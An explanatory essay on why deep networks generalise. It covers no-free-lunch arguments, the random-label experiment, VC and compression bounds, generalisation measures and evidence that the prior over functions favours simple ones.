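# Why the Inductive Bias of Deep Networks Is Hard to Characterise, and What Their Early Layers Tell Us About It

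## What is an inductive bias, and why must a deep network have one?

The inductive bias of a learning procedure is everything in it, apart from the training data, that leads it to generalise to new inputs in one way rather than another. In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined bias as any basis for choosing between generalisations other than agreement with the training examples, and Gordon and desJardins started from his definition in their 1995 survey. Deep neural networks have a bias in this sense, and for many tasks it must be a good one, because they give correct outputs for inputs that were not in their training data. Nobody can yet describe that bias in general. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that a theory is on its way, but they concede that the field has no unified account of why networks perform so well.

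### Learning from labelled examples

Most research on the problem concerns supervised learning, in which a program learns from inputs paired with their correct answers (labels) and must then predict the labels of inputs that come without them. A common test case is CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. Researchers usually train on 50,000 of the pictures and hold back the other 10,000. The training error is the share of training pictures that the trained network misclassifies, and the test error is the same share for the held-back pictures. Generalisation means accuracy on inputs outside the training set, so researchers usually estimate it from the test error.

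A deep network computes its answer in layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the numbers it receives and applies a simple operation to each sum, often replacing negative values with zero. The results pass to the next layer. In an image classifier, the first layer receives the pixels and the last produces a score for each class. The multipliers in these sums are the network's weights, and even a small image network has over a million of them. A representation is the pattern of activity that an input produces in a layer, and a feature is a property of the input that a unit or direction in the layer responds to. The early layers are those nearest the input, though studies differ on where "early" ends.

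Training starts from random weights. A loss function L measures how far the network's outputs lie from the correct labels, and gradient descent repeatedly changes the weights so as to lower it:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

Here θ stands for all the weights, ∇L for the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η for the step size. In practice, engineers use stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each step from a small random batch of examples. Large networks often fit every training example, and a network that does so is called an interpolating network. The loss depends only on the training examples, so once the fit is perfect, the loss does not determine what the network should do on other inputs.

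### Why the data cannot settle the predictions

Suppose, for example, that each input consists of seven yes-or-no values and the output is a single yes or no. There are 2^7 = 128 possible inputs. A function assigns a yes or no to each of them, so there are 2^128 possible functions, about 3.4 × 10^38. If we are given the correct output for 64 of the inputs, the outputs for the other 64 can still be anything, so 2^64 functions fit the labels, about 1.8 × 10^19.

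On any unlabelled input, half of the functions that fit the 64 labels output yes and half output no, 2^63 each. This is because each function that outputs yes on that input has exactly one counterpart that outputs no on it and is the same everywhere else. The split is even whatever the labels were. Even if all 64 labels fit the rule "output yes when the first value is yes", as many functions break the rule on the next input as follow it. More data would not change this. With 127 labelled inputs, two functions remain, and they give different outputs on the last input.

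Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, simulated an unbiased learner on this problem. The learner chose at random among the functions that fitted 64 training cases, and it did no better than chance on the remaining 64. Neural networks trained on the same task did far better when the target function was simple, but poorly when it was very complex.

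The no-free-lunch theorem is the general form of this argument. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) state it as a count in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. With n possible inputs, k possible outputs and m labelled inputs, k^(n−m) functions fit the labels, and exactly k^(n−m−1) of them give any chosen output at any chosen unlabelled input. The better-known version, from Wolpert (1996) in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, compares any two learning algorithms. Loosely speaking, there are as many targets on which the first has lower error on unseen inputs as targets on which the second does. This holds even if the first uses cross-validation, the standard practice of choosing the method that does best on held-back data, and the second chooses the method that does worst.

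The theorem seems to rule out machine learning because it averages over all functions as if they were equally probable. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, object that this assumption is not neutral, since it amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. They draw a narrower lesson from the theorem, that any procedure that turns data alone into predictions must contain a bias. There is also direct evidence that real problems are nothing like a uniform draw from all functions. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, used trained networks to compress the labels of image and tabular datasets well below the length that random labels would need.

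Good generalisation therefore depends on a match between the learner and the problems it has to solve. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) expresses this match as an inner product of two vectors, each with one entry for every possible target function. Ebtekar and colleagues show that the same counting argument applies to learning a bias from earlier problems. Even if a learner knows the complete solutions to all its past problems, the possible solutions to the next one remain evenly split, so some of the bias has to come from outside the data.

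A deep network's inductive bias comes from many sources. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) lists the architecture, the symmetries that designers build into it, the optimiser, the scale of the initial weights and the rule for when to stop training. Together these act as a prior preference among functions, but no designer wrote that preference down, and researchers cannot isolate it in any single component to examine it.

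*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of bias. A restriction bias rules some functions out, while a preference bias keeps them available but ranks them. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) illustrates preference with a polynomial that has many high powers of x and a penalty that grows with the power. The polynomial could fit almost any set of points, but if the points lie on a straight line, the fitted curve is a straight line.

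### The random-label experiment

For decades, textbooks explained generalisation mostly by limits on the set of functions a model could learn. Statistical learning theory measures the capacity of a class of functions, which is roughly its ability to fit arbitrary labels. If the capacity is small for the amount of data, with high probability every function in the class has a test error close to its training error. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested whether this could explain why the image networks of the time generalised.

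They trained each network twice, once on the real data and once on a copy with random labels in place of the true ones, keeping the architecture, optimiser and settings the same. For CIFAR-10 they used four networks, each with between 1.2 and 1.7 million weights: a reduced version of Inception, a small AlexNet and two plain fully connected networks. For ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, they used the full Inception V3. The figures below come from runs without explicit regularisers, which are techniques added to reduce overfitting, such as a penalty on large weights.

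| Network and dataset | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | 85.75% | 100.0% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers, CIFAR-10 | 52.39% | 100.0% | 10.48% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer, CIFAR-10 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |
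| Inception V3, ImageNet | 59.80% | 95.20% | 0.11% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on ImageNet, so the networks had memorised their random labels and learned nothing that carried over to new images. Memorising the labels lengthened training by only a small constant factor. The networks also fitted images whose pixels were pure noise. When Zhang and colleagues corrupted only some of the labels, the networks still fitted the training set perfectly, but the test error rose steadily with the share of bad labels.

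The small Inception network scored about 86% on new images after training on true labels and about 10% after training on random ones. Only the labels differed, so a property that the network has in both runs, such as its size or its ability to fit, cannot account for the gap. Gradient descent found the weights that fit the random labels, so, as Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, the classical account cannot be defended by saying that gradient descent reaches only a small, low-capacity part of what the architecture allows. Explicit regularisers do not explain the network's generalisation either, because adding weight decay and random cropping raised its score with true labels by only about three points, to 89.05%.

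Wilson accepts the observations but disputes the title. A Gaussian process, an older statistical method, reproduces the CIFAR-10 result, fitting noisy labels perfectly while still generalising reasonably. A polynomial of order 150 with the growing penalty can also fit pure noise and still describe structured data sensibly. Long-standing bounds cover such cases by accounting for how probable each function was beforehand instead of counting the functions. This seems right as far as it goes, and it means that the experiment refuted only one family of explanations. But the explanation now depends on the preference among functions, and Sterkenburg and colleagues insist that somebody still has to show why that preference suits the data.

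### From weights to functions

Training adjusts a network's weights, but its predictions depend on the function those weights compute, so studying that preference requires a way to get from weights to functions. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) called this link the parameter-function map. It takes each setting of the weights θ to the function f_θ that the network computes with those weights. They examined the map in a network for the seven-input problem, with two hidden layers of 40 units each and about 2,000 weights, and checked that the network can express almost all of the 2^128 functions.

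Many settings of the weights give the same function. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with all their connections, leaves the output unchanged. A layer of 40 units has 40! equivalent arrangements, around 8 × 10^47, from such swaps alone. If the units replace negative sums with zero, doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights also leaves the output unchanged. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) treats these permutations and rescalings as symmetries of the weight space.

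If every function had an equal share of the weight settings, this redundancy would not matter. The shares are unequal, and the prior over functions, P(f), measures them. It is the probability that a network with randomly drawn weights computes the function f. Mingard and colleagues write it as

P(f) = ∫ 1[f_θ = f] p(θ) dθ

where p(θ) is the distribution from which the initial weights come, and the bracket equals 1 when the weights θ produce f and 0 otherwise. For the toy network one can estimate P(f) by drawing weights many times, reading off the 128 outputs each time and counting how often each table turns up. The probabilities differ by orders of magnitude, as *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) notes in its summary of this work.

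P(f) can break the tie in the seven-input example. We can draw networks with random weights and discard any that contradict one of the 64 labels. The probability that a remaining network outputs yes on a given unlabelled input is then the total P(f) of the functions that fit the labels and output yes there, divided by the total P(f) of all functions that fit the labels. This is exactly one half if all functions are equally probable, but it can be close to 0 or 1 if their probabilities are very unequal, even though half of the functions that fit the labels still output yes.

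### What a network can express, reach and favour

Discussions of generalisation often conflate what a network can express, what training reaches, and how strongly each function is favoured. A network can express a function if some setting of its weights produces it, so what it can express depends only on its architecture. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labelling of n points in d dimensions. For 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, cropped as in their experiment, that is about 102,000 weights, less than a tenth of the number in their networks. The theorem does not establish whether training finds such weights, but in the random-label runs gradient descent did reach functions that fit arbitrary labels.

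Neither result bears on how strongly a network favours one fitting function over another. Networks can approximate nearly any function, including those that fit the training set and fail on every new input, so this ability alone does not explain the success of deep learning, although some popular accounts say it does. P(f) does describe a weighting, but only for random draws. Gradient descent starts at a random draw and then moves, so it may favour functions to a different degree, and Mingard and colleagues therefore define a separate probability that a trained network ends up at f. Some writers use "hypothesis space" for the functions that a network can express and others for those that training can reach, which hides these differences.

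Nobody can tabulate P(f) for a realistic network. There are 10^10,000 ways to assign ten classes to the 10,000 held-back images of CIFAR-10, so estimating P(f) by counting random networks is infeasible. Simon and colleagues stress that researchers can, however, record every weight and activation in a trained network, and they attribute the difficulty of building a theory to the complexity of these systems rather than to anything hidden. The early layers are the easiest to read. First-layer weights attach directly to pixels, so a researcher can print them as small pictures, many of which look like edge detectors, and compare them across networks. People who want to understand the bias look at early layers in large part because they can inspect the features there directly, which they cannot do with the prior.

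## Which hypotheses does a network search?

Describing a network's bias by its hypothesis space, whether that means the functions it can express or those that training reaches, has not explained why deep networks generalise. The generalisation guarantees that give useful numbers for large networks use a weighting over functions instead of a fixed set.

### The functions an architecture can express

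The usual measure of capacity for a set of yes-or-no functions is its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest collection of inputs on which the functions can produce every possible pattern of labels. Straight lines can divide three points in the plane in all eight ways, provided the points do not lie on one line, but they cannot divide any four points in all sixteen ways, so their VC dimension is 3. A network that could express all 2^128 functions of seven yes-or-no values would have a VC dimension of 128. The number of parameters can be a poor guide to the VC dimension. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that the curves sin(αx) have an infinite VC dimension, although they have only one adjustable number, α.

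A finite VC dimension guarantees uniform convergence. For a large enough training set,

Pr[ for every f in H: |true error of f − training error of f| ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ

Here H is the hypothesis space, the probability is over the random draw of the training set, and ε and δ can be as small as we like. The guarantee holds for all functions in H at once, so it holds for whichever one the learner chooses, however it chooses. But because the guarantee must hold for every function in H, a few badly behaved ones can spoil it for all the others.

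Large networks have too much capacity for the guarantee to be informative. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) cites a VC bound on the gap between true and training error for ReLU networks, whose units replace negative sums with zero. The bound grows as depth × width / √m, where m is the number of training examples. Ignoring constants, this comes to about 21 for five layers of 1,024 units and 60,000 examples, which is uninformative because the gap cannot exceed 1.

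Noisy labels cause a separate problem, which Sterkenburg and colleagues also describe. Suppose 10% of labels are wrong at random. Even the best possible function then errs on 10% of new examples, while an interpolating network has zero training error. The gap between the network's test and training error is therefore at least 10 percentage points however much data we collect, so no bound on this gap that shrinks towards zero can hold for such a network.

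### The functions that training finds

Training can reach functions that fit random labels, but it does not return those functions when the labels are real. One could therefore restrict H to the functions that training returns on the real task and apply uniform convergence to them. Nagarajan and Kolter proved that even this can fail, using an example simple enough to work through by hand.

Each input in their example has a short part x₁ that carries the class and a long part x₂ that is pure noise. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The signal is x₁ = 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√m. The noise has D dimensions, with D much larger than m, and follows a Gaussian distribution with variance 32/D in each dimension, so its squared length is close to 32. A linear classifier with weights (w₁, w₂) starts at zero and adds y times the input for each training example, which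 is a gradient step of size 1. It ends with

w₁ = 2mu and w₂ = Σᵢ yᵢ x₂⁽ⁱ⁾

On a new input, the signal contributes w₁·x₁ = 4y to the output. The noise contributes almost nothing, because fresh noise is nearly perpendicular to w₂ when D is large. The classifier therefore gets nearly all new inputs right. On a training input, the noise adds about 32y to the signal's 4y, because w₂ contains that input's own noise. If we reverse the sign of the noise in every training example but keep the signals and labels the same, the output for each example becomes about 4y − 32y = −28y, and the classifier gets every one of them wrong.

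Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the reversed dataset was as probable as the original. Uniform convergence lets us set aside a fraction δ of unlucky datasets, but we must set aside the same ones for all functions. If δ is at most 1/4, at least half of all datasets remain together with their reversed partners. At least one of these datasets yields a classifier with a tiny test error ε but an error of 1 on the reversed partner. The bound must therefore be at least 1 − ε, the gap between these two errors, although the gap between test error and error on the actual training data is below ε. Removing more functions from H cannot help, because H already contains only classifiers that training returns and that generalise well.

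Nagarajan and Kolter found the same behaviour in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to tell apart points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. They moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, which again gave a dataset as probable as the original. The trained network misclassified every point in this new dataset, even with about 60,000 points, while its error on ordinary test data kept falling as the training set grew. They conjecture that deep networks in general learn a boundary that is simple at large scale but has tiny irregularities around the training points. These irregularities do little harm to predictions but make the bound useless.

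Bounds that use the size of the weights also behaved badly on handwritten digits. When Nagarajan and Kolter trained a five-layer network on one example at a time, its test error fell roughly as m^−0.43, where m is the number of training examples, while the bounds grew at least as fast as m^0.68. The bounds behaved better with larger batches.

These results are consistent with the classical theorem that a problem is learnable only if uniform convergence holds. As *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains, uniform convergence can be necessary for learnability in general and still fail to explain how one algorithm generalises on one distribution. The proof behind these results applies only to two-sided bounds, which limit the gap in both directions, and does not cover training with explicit regularisation such as weight decay. Ebtekar and colleagues think it is still unclear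 whether explanations of this kind apply to practical networks.

### Networks that emulate other algorithms

In *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, Abbe and Sandon (2020) proved that stochastic gradient descent can emulate any efficient learning algorithm if the network is designed for the purpose. This counts against the idea that gradient descent itself gives all networks a common bias. Suppose that some algorithm learns a family of yes-or-no functions of n bits with accuracy α, using examples and computing time that grow no faster than a fixed power of n. Then some network of polynomial size, trained by stochastic gradient descent for polynomially many steps, reaches accuracy α minus an amount that vanishes as n grows.

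The theorem assumes that the designer chooses the wiring and the starting weights, instead of drawing the weights at random, and that this choice does not depend on which function in the family is the target. It also assumes that each training step uses a single example and that each example carries extra random bits. The proof uses one part of the network as a circuit that runs the emulated algorithm and another part as its memory. Abbe and Sandon set the weights so that a gradient step leaves the circuit intact and rewrites selected weights in the memory. A correctly predicted example would produce no update, which would distort the data that the emulated algorithm receives, and the random bits prevent this.

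For any fixed exponent c, a single starting network can learn every problem that some algorithm learns with at most n^c examples and n^c computing time per example.

Networks that learn by stochastic gradient descent therefore do not all share one bias. One efficient algorithm may prefer simple functions, while another fits the same examples but gives the opposite answer on every input outside the training set. Each is emulated by some network, so the same training rule produces opposite generalisations. A claim about the bias of deep learning must specify the architecture and the starting weights.

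Batch size matters too. A parity function outputs whether an unknown subset of the n input bits contains an odd number of ones. Ordinary algebra recovers the subset from a modest number of examples, so by the theorem a suitable network can learn parities when trained on one example at a time. Abbe and Sandon proved that gradient descent that averages over all inputs at each step cannot learn them, whatever the starting weights, if each update carries even a minute amount of random noise. With fewer than 2^(n/10) steps and bounded step sizes and gradients, its accuracy stays within 2^(−n/10) of chance. Different parities are uncorrelated, so the averaged gradient barely depends on which parity is the target, and the noise hides the little information that remains.

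None of this shows that ordinary networks behave like hand-built computers. Abbe and Sandon conjecture that, from random starting weights, polynomially many training steps will fail to learn a target that has almost no correlation with the functions random networks compute. If they are right, the set of functions that training can reach in practice is far smaller than the theorem allows, and its extent depends on what random networks compute before training.

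### Weighting functions instead of excluding them

Unlike uniform convergence, which treats all functions in H alike, the Occam bound lets us weight them differently. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), Mingard and colleagues trace the bound to work that David McAllester published in the late 1990s. Before seeing the data, we assign each function f a weight P(f), such that the weights add up to at most 1. We can use the prior over functions or any other weights that meet these conditions.

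Consider a function f with true error ε. It labels a random example correctly with probability 1 − ε, so it fits n independent examples with probability (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn). We accept a total risk δ of being wrong and allot f the share δP(f). The probability e^(−εn) is no larger than this share as soon as

ε ≥ (ln 1/P(f) + ln 1/δ) / n

Call a function bad if its error is above this threshold. The probability that at least one bad function fits the data is at most the sum of the shares, which is at most δ. Hence, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function f that fits all n examples satisfies

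true error of f ≤ (ln 1/P(f) + ln 1/δ) / n

For n = 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound gives these limits:

| P(f) | Limit on the true error |
|---|---|
| 2^−100 | 0.7% |
| 2^−1,000 | 7.0% |
| 2^−10,000 | 69% |
| 2^−20,000 | 139% |

10,000 examples are enough to guarantee that a function with a weight of 2^−100 has an error rate below 1%, even though such a function is extremely improbable. For a function with a weight of 2^−20,000, the same number of examples gives an upper limit on the error rate of more than 100%, which is uninformative.

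The bound also separates real labels from random ones. There are 2^10,000 ways to label 10,000 distinct inputs yes or no. The weights add up to at most 1, so the functions that fit a typical random labelling have a total weight of no more than about 2^−10,000. This gives a bound on the error of about 69%, which is worse than guessing. The bound can be much lower for real labels if functions with a large weight fit them.

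The classical approach is a special case. If every function in a finite set H has weight 1/|H| and all others have weight zero, the formula becomes the textbook bound for a restricted hypothesis space. Restricting the space is therefore a very crude way of weighting functions. Including nearly every function does no harm in itself, as long as the function that fits the data has a large enough weight.

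### What compression bounds explain

To apply the bound to a real network, one needs a weight that one can calculate. Wilson describes a way to get it from file compression. Fix a code in advance, compress the trained network and count the bits, C, in the result. A function with a C-bit description can have a weight for which ln 1/P(f) is at most C ln 2 + 2 ln C. For networks that make some training errors, he uses a related bound:

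true error ≤ training error + √[(ln 1/P(f) + ln 1/δ) / 2n]

PAC-Bayes bounds apply the same idea to a learner that draws its network at random from a distribution Q over good solutions. They replace ln 1/P(f) with the Kullback–Leibler divergence from P to Q, which measures how much information it takes to get from P to Q. This takes fewer bits because the learner doesn't have to specify one exact network.

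The best-known result is from Lotfi and colleagues (2022). By Wilson's account, they proved with at least 95% confidence that a network with millions of weights misclassifies at most 16.6% of CIFAR-10 images. With 50,000 images and no training errors, the square-root formula gives 16.6% if the network compresses to about 500 bytes. Lotfi and colleagues used a PAC-Bayes version, so this figure is only a rough guide to how much compression such a guarantee requires. Later bounds give better-than-trivial guarantees for language models with billions of weights. Some become tighter as the models grow, because larger trained models can compress to smaller files.

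Wilson concludes that deep learning never required a new theory of generalisation, because such bounds use compressibility to define precisely the preference that lets a network fit noise and still predict well. Unlike VC dimension, the bounds also meet Zhang and colleagues' proposed requirement that a measure of generalisation take different values for real and random labels.

The bounds refute the idea that existing mathematics cannot deal with networks that have more weights than examples. However, they do not explain the central step in inductive bias, which is how training finds a compressible solution among so many others. Wilson's procedure begins with a network that any optimiser may have produced, and the bound applies once somebody has found that this network compresses well. Wilson himself calls it an open question why larger networks have a stronger bias towards compression.

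Sterkenburg and colleagues object that such a bound is tight only if the functions that fit the data are compressible under the chosen code, so much of the explanation comes from an assumption about the data. The choice of code is also free, and Ebtekar and colleagues note that one can present any prior as a preference for simplicity by giving short codes to the functions it favours.

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, examined the terms of Lotfi and colleagues' bound separately and found a more specific weakness. The first term is the training error of the compressed network, measured after its weights are rounded. This error was large and grew with the number of training examples until it was close to the compressed network's test error. The complexity term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, stayed almost flat as the training set grew, on both CIFAR-10 and the much easier MNIST digits.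 The guarantee remains valid, but its tightness depends on the errors of a compressed copy. The original networks often make almost no training errors, so the bound explains little about why they generalise.

### Measures of generalisation

Many researchers have looked for a quantity, computed from a trained network and its training data, that predicts the test error. Candidates include the size of the weights, their distance from their starting values and the flatness of the loss around them. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, tested more than 40 such measures on over 10,000 convolutional networks. Some looked promising and others failed in surprising ways. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) tested how well such measures predict which of two networks has the smaller generalisation error.

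Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* that no such measure can be accurate in all cases. Suppose the hypothesis class H has VC dimension d and the training set contains at most d/2 examples. Then any estimate that uses only the training set, the learned function and H has a substantial probability of being wrong by about 1/8 or more for some combinations of algorithm and data.

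The seven-input problem from the previous section shows why. Suppose a learner returns a function that fits 64 of the 128 possible inputs. The function may be exactly the true one, so its error is 0. Or the learner may have guessed the other 64 outputs and got about half of them wrong, so the error is about 1/4. The function and the training data can be identical in both cases, so the estimate must be too. The safest estimate is 1/8, which is off by 1/8 either way.

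Gastpar and colleagues showed that knowing the training algorithm helps only up to a point. If an algorithm learns certain rich families of functions well, no estimate of its error can be accurate for all data distributions, even one that uses a complete description of the algorithm. Parity functions are one such family, and Gastpar and colleagues cite Abbe and Sandon for networks that can learn some of them.

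A held-out test set avoids the problem, but it measures the error without explaining it. Gastpar and colleagues recommend specifying, for every proposed bound, which data distributions or algorithms it is meant for. They acknowledge that a bound may not need to be tight everywhere. That seems fair, since a theory of image classifiers does not have to work for arbitrary labellings of images. Such a theory still needs some assumption about images or training, and most published bounds include none.

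Measures can also fail on ordinary tasks. Zhang and Louis trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on pictures of clothing and calculated its path norm, which combines the sizes of the weights along all routes from input to output. The norm started near 10^5 and fell steadily as the training set grew with one common optimiser, but fluctuated near 10^−1 with another. Reducing the second optimiser's step size tenfold raised the norm to between 10^5 and 10^6. The test error hardly changed. A widely used PAC-Bayes measure was steadier, but its values were nearly the same for MNIST, clothing and CIFAR-10, although CIFAR-10 is much harder.

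Part of the trouble is that these measures depend on the weights, and many settings of the weights compute the same function. Zhang and Louis showed that, in networks that normalise their activity between layers, the weights can be made to grow enormously during training without changing the network's predictions at any step. A measure that depends on the size of the weights then changes by orders of magnitude, although the network generalises exactly as before.

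The measure that did best in their tests is a PAC-Bayes bound that works with functions instead. It uses the total prior probability of all functions that fit the training set, which is the probability that a network with random weights gets every training label right. On two-class versions of the three datasets, the bound came close to the actual test errors, ranked the datasets correctly and followed the decline in error as the training set grew. Zhang and Louis could not calculate this probability directly for a ResNet-50, so they approximated it with a Gaussian process. As a result, the bound does not account for the choice of optimiser or any features the network learns during training.

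## Can the prior over functions be measured?

Researchers can use counting to measure the prior over functions, P(f), only in toy networks and only for the most probable functions. For larger networks, they either treat the layers as infinitely wide or estimate how much of the weight space around one trained network gives similar behaviour. The estimates show that P(f) is extremely uneven and that common architectures favour functions that are simple by several measures. Researchers and philosophers disagree about whether "simple" has any meaning here beyond those measures.

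### Counting random networks

For the seven-input problem, Mingard and colleagues drew 10^8 random settings of the weights of a fully connected network with ten layers, each 40 units wide. They then ranked the functions by how often they turned up. They compared the result with Zipf's law, under which a function's probability is inversely proportional to its rank:

P(f) = 1 / (128 ln 2 × rank of f)

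The factor 128 ln 2, about 89, makes the probabilities of all 2^128 functions add up to roughly 1. In his doctoral thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, Mingard (2025) describes Zipf's law as a universal pattern in the priors of untrained networks and argues that efficient learning requires it. If the probabilities fall more slowly with rank, some error on new inputs is unavoidable, and if they fall faster, the learner underfits many targets.

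The law also shows how little of the prior one can see by counting. If it held exactly, 10^8 draws would give these results:

| Rank of function | P(f) | Expected appearances in 10^8 draws |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 1.1 million |
| 1,000 | 1.1 × 10^−5 | 1,100 |
| 1 million | 1.1 × 10^−8 | 1 |
| 1 trillion | 1.1 × 10^−14 | 0.000001 |

The top million functions would have only about 16% of the total probability. Most draws would therefore land on functions we would expect to see at most once, and we can learn almost nothing about a function's probability from seeing it once.

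One can avoid counting when the network is wide. The output of a random network is a sum of many small random contributions, one from each unit in the last hidden layer. As the layers get wider, the outputs on any set of inputs approach a joint Gaussian distribution. The network then behaves as a Gaussian process, which is determined by the covariance between the outputs for each pair of inputs. One can calculate these covariances from the architecture without sampling any weights.

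Suppose a random network's outputs for two inputs have correlation ρ, and the sign of each output is the label. The network gives both inputs the same label with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, which is 86% for ρ = 0.9. The prior therefore gives more probability to functions that assign the same label to inputs the architecture treats as similar. For thousands of inputs, P(f) is the probability that a Gaussian vector has one particular pattern of signs. This probability has no simple formula, so researchers have to approximate again. Mingard and colleagues checked the approach on the seven-input problem, where exact Gaussian-process calculations closely matched the results of training their much smaller networks.

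### An upper limit on P(f)

Valle Pérez and colleagues argued that P(f) should fall exponentially as functions become more complex. Their bound has the form

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here K(f) is the Kolmogorov complexity of f, the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the function's table of outputs and then stops. The program runs on a fixed universal computer, one that can run any program. A table of 128 yeses has a short program, but most tables of that size have no program much shorter than 128 bits. The numbers a and b depend on the network but not on f. If a is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the upper limit on P(f).

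The bound comes from algorithmic information theory, which studies the shortest descriptions of objects. Suppose that a program of c bits could calculate P(f) for every function. We could then give each function a code word of about log₂ 1/P(f) bits, in the way that file compression gives short codes to common symbols. The code word and the program together describe f, so K(f) can be no longer than the two combined:

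K(f) ≤ log₂ 1/P(f) + c, and therefore P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + c)

A very probable function must therefore be simple, provided that c is small. This reasoning does not rely on anything special about neural networks, and *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* notes that the same kind of bound holds for many other maps from inputs to outputs.

The bound does not give the values of a and b, and it does not imply that simple functions are probable, since a simple function's probability may be far below its limit. Even a learner with no bias satisfies the bound. Such a learner gives every function of seven inputs a probability of 2^−128, and no such function has a complexity much above 128 bits, so the limit is never much lower than 2^−128. Evidence that networks are biased towards simple functions therefore has to come from experiments. Valle Pérez and colleagues found a strong bias of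 this kind in their toy network and in much larger fully connected and convolutional networks applied to CIFAR-10 and MNIST.

### Weakening the bias

In ReLU networks, P(f) barely changes when the initial weights come from a different distribution. Mingard and colleagues saw this as a weakness in the earlier evidence, because it is hard to show that a bias causes good generalisation without varying the bias. They therefore used tanh networks, whose units squash each sum into the range from −1 to 1. Increasing σ, the standard deviation of the initial weights, pushes these networks into what physicists call a chaotic regime and weakens their bias towards simple functions.

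They trained networks with σ = 1 and σ = 8 to fit 64 of the 128 inputs perfectly, from 1,000 random starting points for each target function. On simple targets, the networks with σ = 1 generalised much better and usually learned a function simpler than the target, while the networks with σ = 8 usually learned a more complex one. The advantage shrank as the targets became more complex.

The network with σ = 8 still had a strong bias. Mingard and colleagues estimate that it gave the simplest functions about 10^25 times the average probability. To see why this was not enough, we have to count functions as well as weigh them. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each has a probability proportional to 2^(−aK), their total probability is proportional to

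2^K × 2^(−aK) = 2^((1−a)K)

If a is 1, the two effects cancel and every level of complexity is equally probable. If a is 0.8, a single function with K = 120 is 2^80 times less probable than one with K = 20, but there are 2^100 times as many functions with K = 120. Together they are therefore 2^20 (about a million) times as probable. Mingard and colleagues measured these totals by sampling. They found nearly equal totals across levels of complexity for σ = 1, but for σ = 8 almost all of the probability lay with complex functions.

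They also tested what happens when a learner must discard every function above some maximum complexity. An unbiased learner's error grew in proportion to this maximum. The error of the σ = 1 networks hardly changed once the maximum was above the complexity of the target, because training rarely ended on complex functions even when they were available.

Finally, they combined the prior with the data. If ε(K) is the error of the best functions at complexity K, and there are m training examples, then the probability of ending at complexity K should be proportional to

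P(K) × (1 − ε(K))^m

where P(K) is the total prior probability at that level. The first factor depends only on the network and the second only on the task. For three targets and several sizes of training set, the product predicted the main features of what trained networks did, although the prior came entirely from untrained ones.

The evidence from images is less direct. Mingard and colleagues trained tanh networks on 1,000 MNIST digits and on 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, and test error rose with σ and with the number of layers. They could not measure P(f) for these networks, so they measured how densely the decision boundaries were packed around the data. By this measure, random networks with σ = 2 were more complex than those with σ = 1. This fits the results from the toy problem, but a wider spread of initial weights also changes how training proceeds, so the image experiments alone cannot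 show that the prior caused the rise in error.

### Architectures that favour complex functions

The tanh experiments suggest that the bias towards simplicity depends on design choices. In *Neural Redshift* (2024), Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues tested many such choices on networks with random weights. In their main experiments, each network had two inputs and one output. They evaluated it on a regular grid of points, which turns the function into a greyscale picture, and measured the picture's complexity in three ways: the average frequency of the waves needed to build it, the average order of the polynomials needed to build it, and how well a standard algorithm could compress it.

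ReLU networks produced smooth, simple pictures at every depth and with weights of any size, with almost no variation between random networks. This is partly because multiplying a ReLU unit's weights and bias by ten multiplies its output by ten without changing its shape. This is not true of tanh, Gaussian or sine units, and networks of these units produced much more complex functions when they had larger weights or more layers. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, made the functions simpler. Layer normalisation, which rescales the activity in a layer to a standard mean and spread, made the size of the weights irrelevant. Multiplying internal signals together made the functions more complex, and the width of the layers had no effect.

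Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference among frequencies, whose weights directly set the strengths of waves of every frequency. With random weights, its functions looked like white noise. Gradient descent could train it, but it was practically useless.

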